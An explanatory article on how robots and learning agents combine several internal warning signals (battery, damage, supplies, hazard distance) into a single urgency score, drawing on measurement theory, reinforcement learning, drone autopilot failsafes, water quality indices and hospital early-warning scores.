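# Combining an agent's internal warning signals into one urgency score

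## What are an agent's warning signals, and why merge them into one score?

A robot that works out of reach of its operators has to track its own battery charge, wheel condition, supplies, and distance from anything that could topple or crush it. Each of these can provide a warning signal, or alarm, which is an internal measurement that rises as some part of the machine, or its safety margin, nears failure. Many designs use a formula, the aggregation rule, to combine all the alarms into a single number, the urgency score. This score determines how far the robot sets its task aside to look after itself. Learning machines have used such signals since at least 1998. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, describe a system from that year with a "pain" variable that rose with collisions and a temperature that rose with heavy motor use.

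The worked examples use an invented rover that drills rock samples far from its base. It has four alarms, each running from 0 (no concern) to 1 (failure).

| Alarm | Quantity behind it | Reading of 0 | Reading of 1 | Time from 0 to 1 | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | charge, in watt-hours | 400 (full) | 0 | about a day | park in the sun |
| Damage | share of driving force lost | none | half; the rover can no longer climb | a second (collision) or years (wear) | none in the field; spare the bad wheel |
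| Supplies | drill coolant, in litres | 2 (full) | 0 | weeks | return to the depot |
| Safety | metres to the nearest drop or moving vehicle | 5 or more | 0 | a few seconds | stop or back away |

The rows have little in common except the scale. A morning of sunlight clears a battery alarm completely, but a damage alarm never comes down again. The right response to one alarm can also make another worse, since the sunniest slope may lie next to the drop. Real machines differ in the same ways. *Design of a Health Monitoring System for a Planetary Exploration Rover* (Swinton, McGookin and Thomson, 2024) points out that nobody can repair a rover's hardware after launch. When a motor circuit failed on the Mars rover Spirit, the rover dragged the dead wheel for the rest of its mission. Universe Today's *When Should Robots Take Risks Exploring Other Worlds?* recounts three separate kinds of harm: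 Spirit later got stuck in soft sand, a dust storm forced its twin Opportunity into a hibernation that ended the mission, and years of rough ground broke Curiosity's wheels. Remedies also differ, as in the drone model in NASA's *Overview*, where low charge sends the aircraft to the closest suitable landing place, while a nearby intruder makes it pause and replan its mission. In Emesent's manual for Hovermap, a unit that steers drones, some failsafes cancel themselves once the condition clears, but the one for physical damage is marked "Not abort-able".

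Suppose the rover has 100 watt-hours left, has lost a tenth of its driving force, carries 1.5 litres of coolant and stands 4 metres from a drop. The corresponding alarms read 0.75, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.2. A weighted sum multiplies each alarm by a weight and adds the results. The weights determine how much one alarm must fall to offset a one-unit rise in another. With four equal weights of 0.25, the urgency score is 0.35. Taking the maximum instead gives 0.75.

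### Why designers want one number

The most obvious reason to merge the signals is that the rover has only one body. It can't drive to the sunny slope and the depot at once, so when several alarms are active, something has to decide which one governs the next action. This is called arbitration, and a common scale makes it easy. Arbitration doesn't require a merged score, though, because a fixed list (safety first, then battery, and so on) also settles on one action without adding the signals together.

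A more practical reason is that an emergency routine either starts or doesn't, and the simplest way to trigger it is to compare one number with one threshold. Ramesh, Stolkin and Chiou (2022), in *Robot Vitals and Robot Health*, took this idea from the way hospitals triage patients. They combined five indicators of a wheeled robot's trouble, including slow progress towards its goal, jolting and laser noise, into one health score, because no single indicator may show definitively that a robot is failing. Robots with lower average health over a run tended to take longer to finish, with a rank correlation of −0.93 in simulation and −0.77 on a real robot. This is decent evidence that a merged score can track overall trouble, but much weaker evidence that the score should be a sum. The same experiments suggested that the effects of several problems don't always add, and Ramesh and colleagues left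 the comparison of sums, products and context-dependent weights to others.

The strongest push towards a single number comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from the consequences of its actions. An agent here is any system that observes an environment and acts on it, and its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions from what it observes. After each action the agent receives a reward, a number for how good that action was in that state. In the standard formulation, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out, the agent seeks the policy $\pi$ with the largest expected sum of rewards,

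$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ the action and $R$ the reward function. Since $R$ returns one number, the designer has to merge the four alarms before learning can start. The rover above might simply receive a reward of −0.35.

Researchers disagree about whether one number can represent everything an agent should care about. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising a sum of single-number rewards. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out the conditions a goal must meet for this to hold, without confirming or refuting the hypothesis itself. One condition is completeness, which means the designer must be able to rank any two outcomes. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) single this out as demanding in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. The rover's designer,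 for example, would need a definite answer to whether a cracked wheel is worse than a litre of lost coolant. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton wrote in 2021 that a single reward "can represent weighted combinations of objectives", which is true but limited. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) replies by arguing against relying on single-number rewards.

### Trigger, reward, report

Designers put a merged score to three uses, and a formula that is good enough for one can fail at another.

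As a **trigger**, the score starts emergency behaviour when it crosses a threshold. Only whether it crosses matters, so the designer could square every score and the threshold without changing the robot's behaviour. The planetary rover of Swinton and colleagues uses the score less directly, to adjust how large an error the fault detector tolerates. They average four indicators, each between 0 and 1, into a probability $P$ that performance has degraded, and then define health as 1 minus the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the two outcomes "faulty" and "not faulty". In simulation, health dropped when they injected a gyroscope error or a dead motor. But entropy is zero whenever the outcome is certain, so health is lowest at $P = 0.5$ and returns to 1 when all four indicators are at their maximum. The rule is therefore only safe while $P$ stays below 0.5.

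When the score is used as a **reward**, the agent learns from it. EVAAA, a virtual survival world described in AlphaGalileo's *A Life-Inspired Framework for More Autonomous and Adaptive AI*, rewards agents for keeping satiation, hydration, body temperature and damage within viable ranges. Several agents in Moerland and colleagues' survey use a single "well-being" value, a constant minus the weighted sum of all deviations from the desired levels (a later section discusses this construction as "drive"). The size of every difference between rewards matters because the agent adds rewards up over time and weighs a small loss now against a large one later, so squaring the scores would generally teach it a different policy.

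When the score is used as a **report**, a person reads it to see how the robot is doing, so it has to be easy to read as well as correct. A trigger or a reward doesn't have to be easy to read. In *Robot Health Indicator* (Ramesh, Englund and colleagues, 2023), eight operators were given a coloured health bar like those in video games, green above 0.7 and red below 0.5. With the bar, they drove the robot by hand for 65% of the time it was unhealthy, compared with 45% without it.

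### A delivery rover that flees from a drone

Chiu, Araiza-Illan and Eder (2017), in *Risk-based Triggering of Bio-inspired Self-Preservation to Protect Robots from Threats*, built a complete trigger and published nearly every number in it. Their simulated rover carries a parcel to a goal while a drone tries to catch it. Four cues enter the score with equal weights:

$$r_{\text{total}} = 0.25\,r_d + 0.25\,r_p + 0.25\,r_v + 0.25\,r_b.$$

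To compute the distance cue $r_d$, the rover divides 100 by its distance to the drone in metres. It takes five samples of this value, about one a second, computes their slope, and multiplies the slope by a constant meant to keep the result between 0 and 1. If the drone is falling back, the cue is 0. The rover computes the sound cue $r_p$ the same way, but starts from 60 divided by the distance. The speed cue $r_v$ uses the change in distance over two seconds. The battery cue $r_b$ rises steadily from 0 at the start to 1 after 600 seconds, when the charge runs out.

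At a score of 0.2, the rover flees by driving towards its goal at double speed. Above a second, higher threshold it flees erratically, randomising its heading like zigzagging prey, and above a third, higher still, it drives to a fixed hiding place. The paper gives these two higher thresholds as 30 and 40, but with these weights the weighted sum of four cues between 0 and 1 can't exceed 1. Both behaviours did occur in the tests, so either the thresholds should be 0.3 and 0.4 or the cues went above 1.

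Chiu and colleagues tested rovers on 150 random layouts of rover, drone, goal and hiding place. On each layout they ran a rover with all three behaviours, one that could only flee, and one that never reacted. Each rover faced a persistent drone and, in separate runs, a cautious one that gives up to save its battery. That made 900 runs of at most 80 seconds each. The drone moved at 0.5 metres a second, which was the rover's normal speed and half its fleeing speed.

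| Outcome, out of 150 runs | All three behaviours | Fleeing only | No reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent drone: rover reached the goal | 116 | 138 | 138 |
| Persistent drone: drone caught the rover | 32 | 12 | 11 |
| Cautious drone: rover reached the goal | 143 | 145 | 145 |
| Cautious drone: drone caught the rover | 6 | 2 | 5 |

The trigger was no better than doing nothing at getting the parcel delivered, and with the full repertoire it was worse. Against the persistent drone, the full repertoire saved the rover in 8 of the 11 layouts where a rover that didn't react had lost to the drone, but it lost the rover in 29 of the 138 layouts where doing nothing had worked. Chiu and colleagues put more weight on distance. In 114 of the 138 persistent-drone runs that the fleeing-only rover survived, it had moved farther from the drone. They also concede that the behaviours need redesigning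 until they beat "doing nothing".

The score probably caused less of this than the table suggests. Simple fleeing started in 148 of the 150 persistent-drone runs, so the tests mostly compare fleeing with not fleeing. They included no rover that fled from the first second and none with separate alarms, so they can't isolate the effect of merging. The score did cause one failure, though. Chiu and colleagues saw the rover switch back and forth between its hiding place and its goal as the risk rose and fell, sometimes getting stuck in one area while the drone closed in. This happens easily because the cues respond to changes in distance rather than to distance itself. Once the rover gains a little ground, the distance and sound cues drop to 0, however near the drone still is, and the rover turns back to its delivery.

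The battery cue has a different problem. A rover with a low battery needs to recharge, but the score can only choose among responses to a drone. When no drone is present, an empty battery adds only 0.25 to the score. With the fleeing threshold at 0.2, the rover starts to flee after 480 seconds, when four fifths of its charge is gone, and spends the rest fleeing at double speed from a drone that isn't there. With the threshold at 0.3, it ignores the battery until it stops dead. This is an instance of eclipsing, where the score looks acceptable although one signal is critical. No threshold in between helps, and a larger weight would only make the rover flee sooner. The tests didn't reveal the problem because in 80 seconds the battery cue reaches only 0.13 and adds about 0.03 to the score.

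The remaining three cues are all functions of the drone's distance. Sound is the clearest case, since the simulator doesn't record any and instead divides 60 by the distance. Under the ordinary definition of a slope, the sound cue equals the distance cue times 1.05. (The printed formula divides by the spread of the scores instead of the spread of the times, presumably by mistake, which makes the factor 2.9.) At a weight of 0.25, the distance cue alone would have to reach 0.8 before the rover fled an approaching drone, but with the sound cue added, it only has to reach 0.39. The designers gave the four cues equal weights, "considered to have equal impact", but three quarters of the total weight goes to one danger, the drone.

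Statisticians who build composite indices know this problem well. For any weighted sum of signals $x_i$ with weights $w_i$,

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i\Big) = \sum_i w_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_i) + \sum_{i \neq j} w_i w_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_i, x_j).$$

Because of the covariance terms, a signal that moves together with others accounts for more of the variance in the total. *Purely analytic composites* (2026) describes the result as unknown implicit weights on top of the ones the designer chose, and it calls it an error to believe that standardised, equally weighted indicators contribute equally. Suppose the three drone cues rose and fell in perfect step, and the battery cue varied just as much but independently. The battery cue would then account for a tenth of the variance of the score, even though its weight is 0.25. *Ratings and rankings* (2011) notes that index builders often ask experts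 to divide 100 tokens among the variables, which only makes sense if weights measure importance, and they don't when the variables are correlated.

Having several signals for the same danger can be useful. If the rover had a real microphone and a real rangefinder, each with its own errors, averaging the two would give a steadier estimate of how close the drone is than either alone. It would then make sense to combine the two readings into one distance alarm before deciding how much that alarm should weigh against the battery.

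## When does it make sense to add a battery alarm to a damage alarm?

Unlike a microphone and a rangefinder, a battery alarm and a damage alarm do not reflect a common quantity. A designer can add them because both are numbers between 0 and 1, but the total may then depend on choices unrelated to the rover's state.

### Scales and the test of meaningfulness

Measurement theory sorts scales by how much about them is arbitrary. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the readings matters. An engineer who grades wheel wear from 1 to 5 by looking at photographs could use the labels 1, 2, 3, 7 and 20 instead without losing information. On an interval scale, the zero and the unit are both arbitrary, as with motor temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. On a ratio scale, the zero is fixed and only the unit is arbitrary. Battery charge is an example, because an empty battery reads 0 in both watt-hours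 and joules.

*Meaningful, useful and legitimate information in the use of index numbers* (Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs, 2025) defines a statement as meaningful if every permissible change of scale leaves its truth or falsity unchanged. "80 °F is twice 40 °F" is not meaningful, because the same temperatures in Celsius are 26.67 and 4.44. For an urgency score, the statement to test is "this state is more urgent than that one".

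In state A, the rover has 100 watt-hours left and has lost a tenth of its driving force. In state B, it has 200 watt-hours left and has lost a quarter. So far the damage alarm has been set to reach 1 when half the force is gone, but a designer who cares only about flat ground could reasonably set it to reach 1 at total loss instead, which would halve every damage reading.

| State | Battery alarm | Damage alarm (1 = half lost) | Average | Damage alarm (1 = all lost) | Average |
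|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.475 | 0.1 | 0.425 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |

State B is more urgent on the first scale and state A on the second, although neither the rover nor the weights have changed. Changing units can also reverse a comparison of real data. Welsch's *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices* averages Dutch figures for sulphur and phosphorus pollution for 1980 and for 1985. The average falls from 258 to 255 with phosphorus in kilotons, but rises from 1635 to 1650 with phosphorus in units of 100 tonnes.

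Ordinal readings are even harder to add, because one part of an ordinal scale can also be stretched without changing what the readings mean. Marichal and Mesiar (2009), in *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*, rule out the arithmetic mean for such readings but allow the median if all the variables share one ordinal scale. The engineer's wear grades are ordinal, so they don't belong in a weighted sum.

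### Weights are exchange rates

The weights in a sum set only the exchange rates between alarms, so one unit of alarm $j$ is worth $w_j/w_r$ units of alarm $r$. Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, use this to criticise the common practice among index builders, including the OECD, of giving larger weights to variables they consider more important. A variable's importance doesn't depend on how it is measured. An exchange rate changes with the units, so a weight in a sum can't express importance.

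Even equal weights determine how much of one quantity offsets another in the rover's score. One unit of alarm stands for 400 watt-hours, 50 percentage points of driving force, 2 litres of coolant or 5 metres of clearance. So 8 watt-hours offset a percentage point of driving force, 200 offset a litre of coolant, and 80 offset a metre of clearance. If the rover gains 80 watt-hours in the sun, it can move a metre closer to the drop without changing its score, whether it moves from 5 metres to 4 or from 1 metre to the edge.

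When each alarm is normalised to the range 0 to 1, the end points set these trade-off rates, usually without anyone noticing. If the designer fits a 600 watt-hour battery and rescales the alarm so that 0 still means full, a percentage point of driving force now counts the same as 12 watt-hours instead of 8, even though the weights haven't changed. Munda and Nardo make the same point with a trade-off between protected species and national income. Even after they divide each variable by its highest value, switching from total income to income per head changes the required ratio of weights about threefold.

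Munda and Nardo recommend deriving the weights from the trades instead. With $N$ variables, the designer makes $N-1$ judgements of the form "these two states are equally bad" and solves for the weights, which must add up to 1. Suppose an engineer would give up 20 watt-hours to save a percentage point of driving force, 40 to save a litre of coolant and 200 to stay a metre farther from the drop. A full unit of each alarm is then worth 400 watt-hours for battery, 1,000 for damage, 80 for supplies and 1,000 for safety, which gives weights of about 0.16, 0.40, 0.03 and 0.40. They admit that this is much harder than rating importance and that it needs readings without uncertainty. A deeper problem is that a weighted sum of these alarms fixes a single rate of exchange between metres and watt-hours, although a metre hardly matters when the rover is 5 metres from the drop and matters enormously at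 1 metre.

Learning systems often take the end points of each scale from data, so how much a unit of each signal counts depends on what the system has encountered. *MOON-RL* (2026), a method for design problems with several objectives, uses fixed scaling factors that its developers chose from the ranges in a small set of feasible designs. On one problem the factors are 0.1 and 20. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) rescales each objective's return by the lowest and highest values seen so far in training. If someone scaled the rover's battery alarm that way, and the charge had never dropped below 300 watt-hours, one unit on the alarm's scale would stand for 100 watt-hours. After the first flat battery, one unit would stand for 400 watt-hours, and each watt-hour would count a quarter as much as before.

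Two groups have reached opposite conclusions about a related method, which divides each objective by its own spread. Both start from an algorithm that samples a group of attempts and scores each one relative to the rest. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, found that when they summed the rewards first, the reward with the largest variance dominated. A language model trained this way to translate English into easily readable Japanese wrote simple English instead, which scored 0.99 for readability. Dividing each reward by its standard deviation within the group before summing fixed this. Another language model then judged the translations better than the untrained model's 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for the summed version. The ranking of attempts also stays the same if a reward's unit or zero point changes, because the division cancels the unit.

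Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control*, show what this costs. If the designer picks weights $w_i$ and the objectives have spreads $s_i$ under the current policy, the agent in effect learns from the weights

$$\tilde w_i = \frac{w_i/s_i}{\sum_j w_j/s_j}.$$

After normalisation, the effective weights match the chosen weights only when all the objectives have equal spreads. On smooth ground, for instance, the rover's battery alarm might vary by 0.2 and its damage alarm by 0.02. Equal weights would then become 0.09 for battery and 0.91 for damage, and they would shift whenever the rover changed its behaviour. Rownak and colleagues tested this on a simulated hybrid truck with six costs, including fuel, battery ageing and emissions. When they normalised each cost before weighting it, the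 resulting policy responded little to the weights and overshot the permitted final charge by up to 0.3 percentage points. That comparison rests on one retraining, but the change in weights follows from the algebra alone.

The two results are compatible. Readability scores have units that nobody can interpret, so giving each reward equal influence is a sensible default. Watt-hours and metres are meaningful units, so a designer who has worked out how much of one to trade for the other should keep that rate fixed.

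### Which rules survive a change of units?

In *Meaningful environmental indices*, Ebert and Welsch (2004) asked which indices are meaningful for each type of scale. The index only has to rank states. The ranking must be continuous, so that tiny changes in the readings can't make it jump, and strictly increasing, so that a rise in any one variable always raises the index. It must also stay the same under every permissible change of scale. Welsch summarises the main results as follows.

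| What the designer may choose freely | Rules that keep the ranking |
|---|---|
| A separate zero and a separate unit for each variable | None |
| A separate zero for each variable, one unit for all | Weighted sum |
| A separate unit for each variable, zeros fixed | Weighted geometric mean, for strictly positive readings |
| One unit for all variables, zeros fixed | Many, including weighted sums and geometric means |

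The weighted geometric mean multiplies the readings after raising each to a power, $\prod_i x_i^{a_i}$ with positive exponents $a_i$ that add up to 1. It passes because changing the units multiplies each $x_i$ by some constant $c_i$, and

$$\prod_i (c_i x_i)^{a_i} = \Big(\prod_i c_i^{a_i}\Big)\prod_i x_i^{a_i}.$$

The bracket is the same for every state, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them. In a sum, the constant multiplies only one term, so when one state is worse on the first variable and the other is worse on the second, a large enough constant can make either state score as more urgent.

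Only a product of powers, or an increasing function of one, always ranks states the same way when units change. If each variable is replaced by its logarithm, changing a unit adds a constant to that variable, so the ranking must stay the same when any constants are added. Suppose that raising log battery by one amount and lowering log damage by another leaves urgency unchanged from one state. The same step must then leave urgency unchanged from every state, and so must repeating, reversing or halving it. If urgency is also continuous, the states of equal urgency form parallel straight lines, or flat surfaces when there are more than two variables. The index is therefore a weighted sum of logarithms, or an increasing function of one, and exponentiating the sum gives the product of powers.

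The equally weighted geometric mean is 0.39 for state A and 0.50 for state B on the first damage scale, and 0.27 and 0.35 on the second, so B is more urgent on both scales. *Geometric Mean Quantity Indices with Benefit-of-the-Doubt Weights* (Van Puyenbroeck and Rogge, 2019) lists this robustness among the advantages of geometric averages and gives the Human Development Index, which ranks countries, as an example of the switch to them. The geometric mean also suits an agent that learns from the score as a reward, because a change of units multiplies every reward by the same factor and doesn't change the best policy.

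The geometric mean suits the rover less well than it seems to. The theorem covers only strictly positive readings, but an undamaged rover with a flat battery would score 0. Each alarm's zero also has to be fixed, but where "no concern" begins is a matter of opinion. If the designer decides that the battery is no concern above 250 watt-hours, the battery alarms become 0.6 for state A and 0.2 for state B. On the first damage scale, the geometric means are then 0.35 and 0.32, so state A is now more urgent. If the designer can choose both ends of every alarm, the rover belongs in the first row of the table, where no rule that counts every alarm passes.

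Measuring what the rover has left, instead of what it has lost, gives better zeros, since 0 watt-hours and 0 metres are physical facts. But it also changes which state is more urgent. State A has a quarter of its charge and four fifths of its usable driving force left, and state B has half of each. The products are 0.2 and 0.25, so state A is now more urgent, whereas the product of the original alarms made state B more urgent. Changing the units affects neither product. The designer can use the test of meaningfulness to catch an arbitrary unit, but not to choose which quantity to measure.

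### Converting alarms into a shared unit

A weighted sum is safe when something outside the formula determines how much of one quantity is equivalent to one unit of the other. Welsch gives the example of over-fertilised water, where ten kilotons of nitrogen do about as much harm as one kiloton of phosphorus. Anyone can then convert the nitrogen to its phosphorus equivalent and add the two in any unit of mass.

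The shared unit has to measure harm, however. Roberts and colleagues describe early air-pollution studies in the United States that added up pollutants by mass. That sum passes the test of meaningfulness, and carbon monoxide made up more than half of it. But the official daily limits at the time allowed 7,800 units of carbon monoxide and only 330 of nitrogen dioxide. When researchers divided the amount of each pollutant by its limit, carbon monoxide fell to just over 2% of the total. Roberts and colleagues also doubt the corrected sum, because it treats five pollutants at 20% of their harmful levels as equal to one at 100%.

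For a machine, one natural candidate is the probability of losing it. Suppose the chances that the rover is lost within the next hour are 2% through its battery, 1% through damage, 0.1% through supplies and 3% through a fall. If these are independent, the overall chance is

$$1 - (0.98 \times 0.99 \times 0.999 \times 0.97) \approx 0.060,$$

and simply adding the four gives 0.061. In this case adding a battery alarm to a damage alarm makes complete sense, and it needs no weights, because each term is already a share of the same loss. Even if the causes are linked, the overall chance can't exceed the sum. The difficulty is getting the numbers. Few rovers have ever been lost, and each probability has to take account of the other alarms, since a dragging wheel also drains the battery.

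Time to failure is easier to estimate. At the rates in the first table, a rover with 100 watt-hours, 1.5 litres of coolant and 4 metres of clearance has about six hours of charge, weeks of coolant and a few seconds before a fall. Adding these times would be pointless, because the weeks of coolant would dominate the total. Urgency depends on how the time left compares with the time the remedy takes. Six hours of charge is plenty if the sunny slope is ten minutes away, but too little if it is eight hours away.

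PX4, an autopilot program for drones, makes this comparison for the battery. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* describes a distance-aware return that sends the drone home when the remaining flight time drops to the time needed to get back. The autopilot estimates the time needed along the planned return path, including climb, descent and landing, then multiplies it by a safety factor and adds a fixed allowance. With a factor of 1.2 and an allowance of 60 seconds, a drone ten minutes from home would turn back with 13 minutes of flight left, and a drone one minute away with 2 minutes 12 seconds. For batteries that PX4 measures itself, it calculates the remaining time from the state of charge, the capacity and the average current. Once the return has started, PX4 doesn't cancel it if the estimate improves, which avoids the switching back and forth that trapped the delivery rover of Chiu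 and colleagues.

The conversion needs information that a plain percentage doesn't, and PX4 lists several situations in which the distance-aware return never triggers:

- The autopilot has no estimate of remaining flight time. This happens if nobody has entered the capacity of a battery that PX4 measures (by default it is unset), or if a battery that reports its own state leaves out the data needed.
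- The drone has no valid home position or no valid global position.
- The drone has a valid mission loaded and uses either of two return types for which PX4 doesn't estimate the time to follow the mission.

When the flight-time estimate is missing, the operator gets no warning either. The operator also has to select one of the two battery settings that include the feature. Under all the others, PX4 only advises a return. A simpler failsafe that acts at fixed percentages of charge remains as a backup. Designers who convert alarms into times should keep a similar backup, because the converted alarm can fail while the battery gauge still works.

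### Alarms that resist conversion

Damage is hard to express as time to failure, because a worn wheel doesn't fail at a reliably predictable time and a collision gives almost no warning. But damage does affect the time needed to avoid a failure, since a rover that has lost a quarter of its driving force may need longer to reach the sun. Running out of coolant ends the drilling but not the rover, so it is a different loss from a flat battery, and measuring both in hours doesn't make them equally bad.

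The hardest case is combining harm to people with harm to the machine in one score. Expressing both as a probability of loss doesn't make them comparable, because injuring someone and losing the rover are very different losses even if each has a 1% chance of happening. To add them, a designer would have to decide how many rovers an injury is worth. Economists do assign monetary values to injuries, but a designer who used those values would be building a contested moral judgement into a weight.

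PX4 handles boundaries that a drone must not cross, for safety or legal reasons, without an exchange rate. The operator can draw a virtual fence, with a second one inside it. At the inner fence the drone might stop and hover. If it still crosses the outer one, the operator can have the autopilot end the flight by shutting down its controllers, which may destroy the drone. No amount of remaining charge buys an extra metre beyond the fence. (The shutdown is dangerous in itself, so PX4 leaves it disabled until the operator enables it.)

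The rover's own safety alarm has the same problem, though it is harder to notice because both parts of the alarm use the same unit. The alarm measures the distance in metres to the nearest drop or moving vehicle. A drop threatens only the rover, while a collision with a vehicle could also hurt a driver. The alarm reads 0.2 at 4 metres from either hazard, so no weight on the alarm can treat them differently. The designer has to split it into two alarms before deciding how to combine the signals.

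## What does a merged score hide, and what does it detect better?

Splitting the safety alarm removes one confusion, but any formula that turns several alarms into one number still gives many different states the same score. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses the rover's four original alarms. An average of 0.3 could mean that the rover has a nearly flat battery and no other trouble, that it is half a metre from a drop with plenty of charge, or that all four alarms read exactly 0.3. These states need different remedies, but the score can't distinguish them.

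### Eclipsing, ambiguity and compensation

The terms for these errors come from people who build pollution indices. A water quality index typically converts measurements such as oxygen, bacteria and nutrients into component scores, then merges them into one score for a stretch of river. D'Costa (2008), in *Development of Source and Treated Water Quality Indicators For Drinking Water*, takes the terms "eclipsing" and "ambiguity" from Ott's 1978 book on environmental indices. Eclipsing is the error that hid the delivery rover's empty battery behind an acceptable score. Ambiguity is the opposite error, in which the index indicates poor quality although none of its components does.

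*Describing water quality with aggregate index* (Swamee and Tyagi, 2000) treats both as defects and proposes a formula meant to avoid them. Their later paper, *Improved Method for Aggregation of Water Quality Subindices* (2007), identifies a third defect called rigidity, where adding variables can make the index look worse even if the water isn't.

Compensation means that a good reading on one signal cancels a bad reading on another, as when 80 watt-hours of charge made up for a metre of clearance. Some compensation is deliberate, but it does harm when a good reading still offsets a signal that has reached the point of failure. *Using penalty functions to evaluate aggregation models for environmental indices* (2010) therefore measures compensation, eclipsing, ambiguity and rigidity on continuous scales, whereas earlier work had mostly treated each property as either present or absent.

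With a plain sum, moving the threshold only exchanges one error for another. Suppose the rover should react whenever any single alarm reaches 0.8, and should carry on whenever all four are below 0.5. One alarm at 0.8 with the rest at 0 gives a sum of 0.8, so the threshold can't be higher than that. But four alarms just under 0.5 give a sum of almost 2, so the threshold can't be lower than 2. A different formula helps. The designer can raise each alarm $x_i$ to a power $p$, add the results and take the root:

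$$\Big(\sum_i x_i^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

A lone alarm at 0.8 still scores 0.8, but four alarms just under 0.5 now score just under $0.5 \times 4^{1/p}$. That limit is 1.0 for $p = 2$, which is too high, and 0.79 for $p = 3$, so a threshold of 0.8 then separates the two cases. With ten alarms just under 0.5, $p$ has to be about 5. This agrees with D'Costa's account that both errors tend to grow as an index includes more variables and that the power formula reduces them. As $p$ grows further, the score approaches the value of the largest alarm.

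### One severe alarm or four moderate ones?

In state C, the battery alarm reads 0.9 and the other three read 0.1. The rover has 40 watt-hours left, about two and a half hours of charge, but is otherwise in good condition. In state D, all four alarms read 0.35. The rover has 260 watt-hours left, has lost 17.5% of its driving force, carries 1.3 litres of coolant and is 3.25 metres from a drop.

The table compares five aggregation rules. The Euclidean norm is the power formula with $p = 2$. The last rule takes the geometric mean of the remaining margins (1 minus each alarm), so lower values are worse. The last column shows the level at which four equal alarms would score as badly as state C under each rule.

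| Rule | State C | State D | More urgent | Four equal alarms that match C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.2 | 1.4 | D | 0.30 |
| Euclidean norm | 0.92 | 0.70 | C | 0.46 |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.35 | C | 0.90 |
| Geometric mean of alarms | 0.17 | 0.35 | D | 0.17 |
| Geometric mean of margins | 0.52 | 0.65 | C | 0.48 |

The sum doesn't depend on how the trouble is spread across the alarms. State C would have the same score if the battery alarm fell to 0.3 and each of the other alarms rose to 0.3.

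The norm responds to every alarm, but mostly to the large ones. In state C, a small rise in the battery alarm raises the score nine times as much as an equal rise in any other alarm. State C ranks as more urgent at any power above about 1.3, not only at 2, so a designer who chooses between a sum and a norm out of habit is also deciding which of these two rovers needs help first.

The maximum depends only on the worst alarm. If damage, supplies and safety all rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the score for state C would still be 0.9. The score also doesn't change when a lesser alarm falls, so an agent rewarded on it would gain nothing directly by backing away from a drop while its battery alarm was higher.

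The geometric mean of the alarms is the most dangerous of the five for this purpose. Its ranking stayed the same when units changed, but low alarms can hide high ones in it. If the battery in state C went flat, the score would rise only from 0.17 to 0.18. The same formula behaves almost the opposite way when applied to margins. If the battery margin halves from 0.1 to 0.05, the product of the margins halves too, and raising the other three margins from 0.9 to 1 would multiply it by only 1.37. Good readings elsewhere can make up for a slightly worse battery, but not for one that is running out, and a margin of 0 makes the score 0.

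*Water Quality Indices*, a review by Kachroud, Trolard and colleagues (2019), covers many indices, including Nemerow's from 1971, which combines the average with the maximum. An equal mix of the two would give 0.6 for state C and 0.35 for state D, and it would still rise if one of the lesser alarms did. In another example from the review, three indices applied to the same variables for Colombian drinking water gave scores of 85, 25 and 77 out of 100, with ratings of "good", "very poor" and "polluted". The merging formula doesn't explain all of that disagreement, because the indices also differ in where they draw their class limits.

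Walsh and Wheeler (2013), in *Water quality indices and benefit-cost analysis*, found that the choice of formula determined whether a 2003 US rule on pollution from large livestock farms appeared to be worth its cost. They took the six water measurements that the Environmental Protection Agency had used to assess the rule and merged the same data in four ways. High scores mean clean water here, so the minimum corresponds to the rover's maximum alarm. The estimated benefits were $82 million with the arithmetic mean, $287 million with the geometric mean, $359 million with the minimum and $504 million with a form of harmonic mean, which gives low readings even more influence than the geometric mean does.

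Their test on Ohio's rivers shows where the differences come from. Faecal bacteria were the worst problem in most places, with an average component score of about 2 out of 100. Raising that score by five points adds 1.15 points to the arithmetic mean, whether the score starts at 2 or 90. It raises the geometric mean by a third if the score starts at 2, but by only about 1% if it starts at 90. Nitrogen and phosphorus weren't the worst variable in any stretch of river, so reducing them had zero value under the minimum.

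Walsh and Wheeler favour keeping the geometric mean, partly because of a 1974 exercise in which more than 100 water specialists rated real stream samples. The arithmetic index averaged 10 to 15 points above their ratings, while the geometric index differed by only 6 points, in both directions. This is reasonable support for the geometric mean of margins, but it only shows that the formula matches expert opinion. If the specialists overlook dangerous combinations of mild problems, an index that matches their ratings will also fail to detect them.

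### Scores that hospitals have checked against outcomes

Hospitals can check a score against what happened to the patient, which is better than relying on expert opinion. Their results support raising the alarm when several readings are only slightly abnormal, which looks a lot like ambiguity.

The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) describes the current version of a score introduced in 2012. Staff measure breathing rate, oxygen saturation, systolic blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature. Each measurement gets 0 to 3 points depending on how far it is from normal, and a patient who needs extra oxygen gets 2 more, so the total runs from 0 to 20. A total of 5 or more triggers an urgent review, and 7 or more triggers an emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills. For example, a patient gets 2 points for taking 22 breaths a minute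 and 1 point each for a pulse of 100, a temperature of 38.5 °C and a systolic pressure of 105. This patient reaches 5 even though no single reading is alarming.

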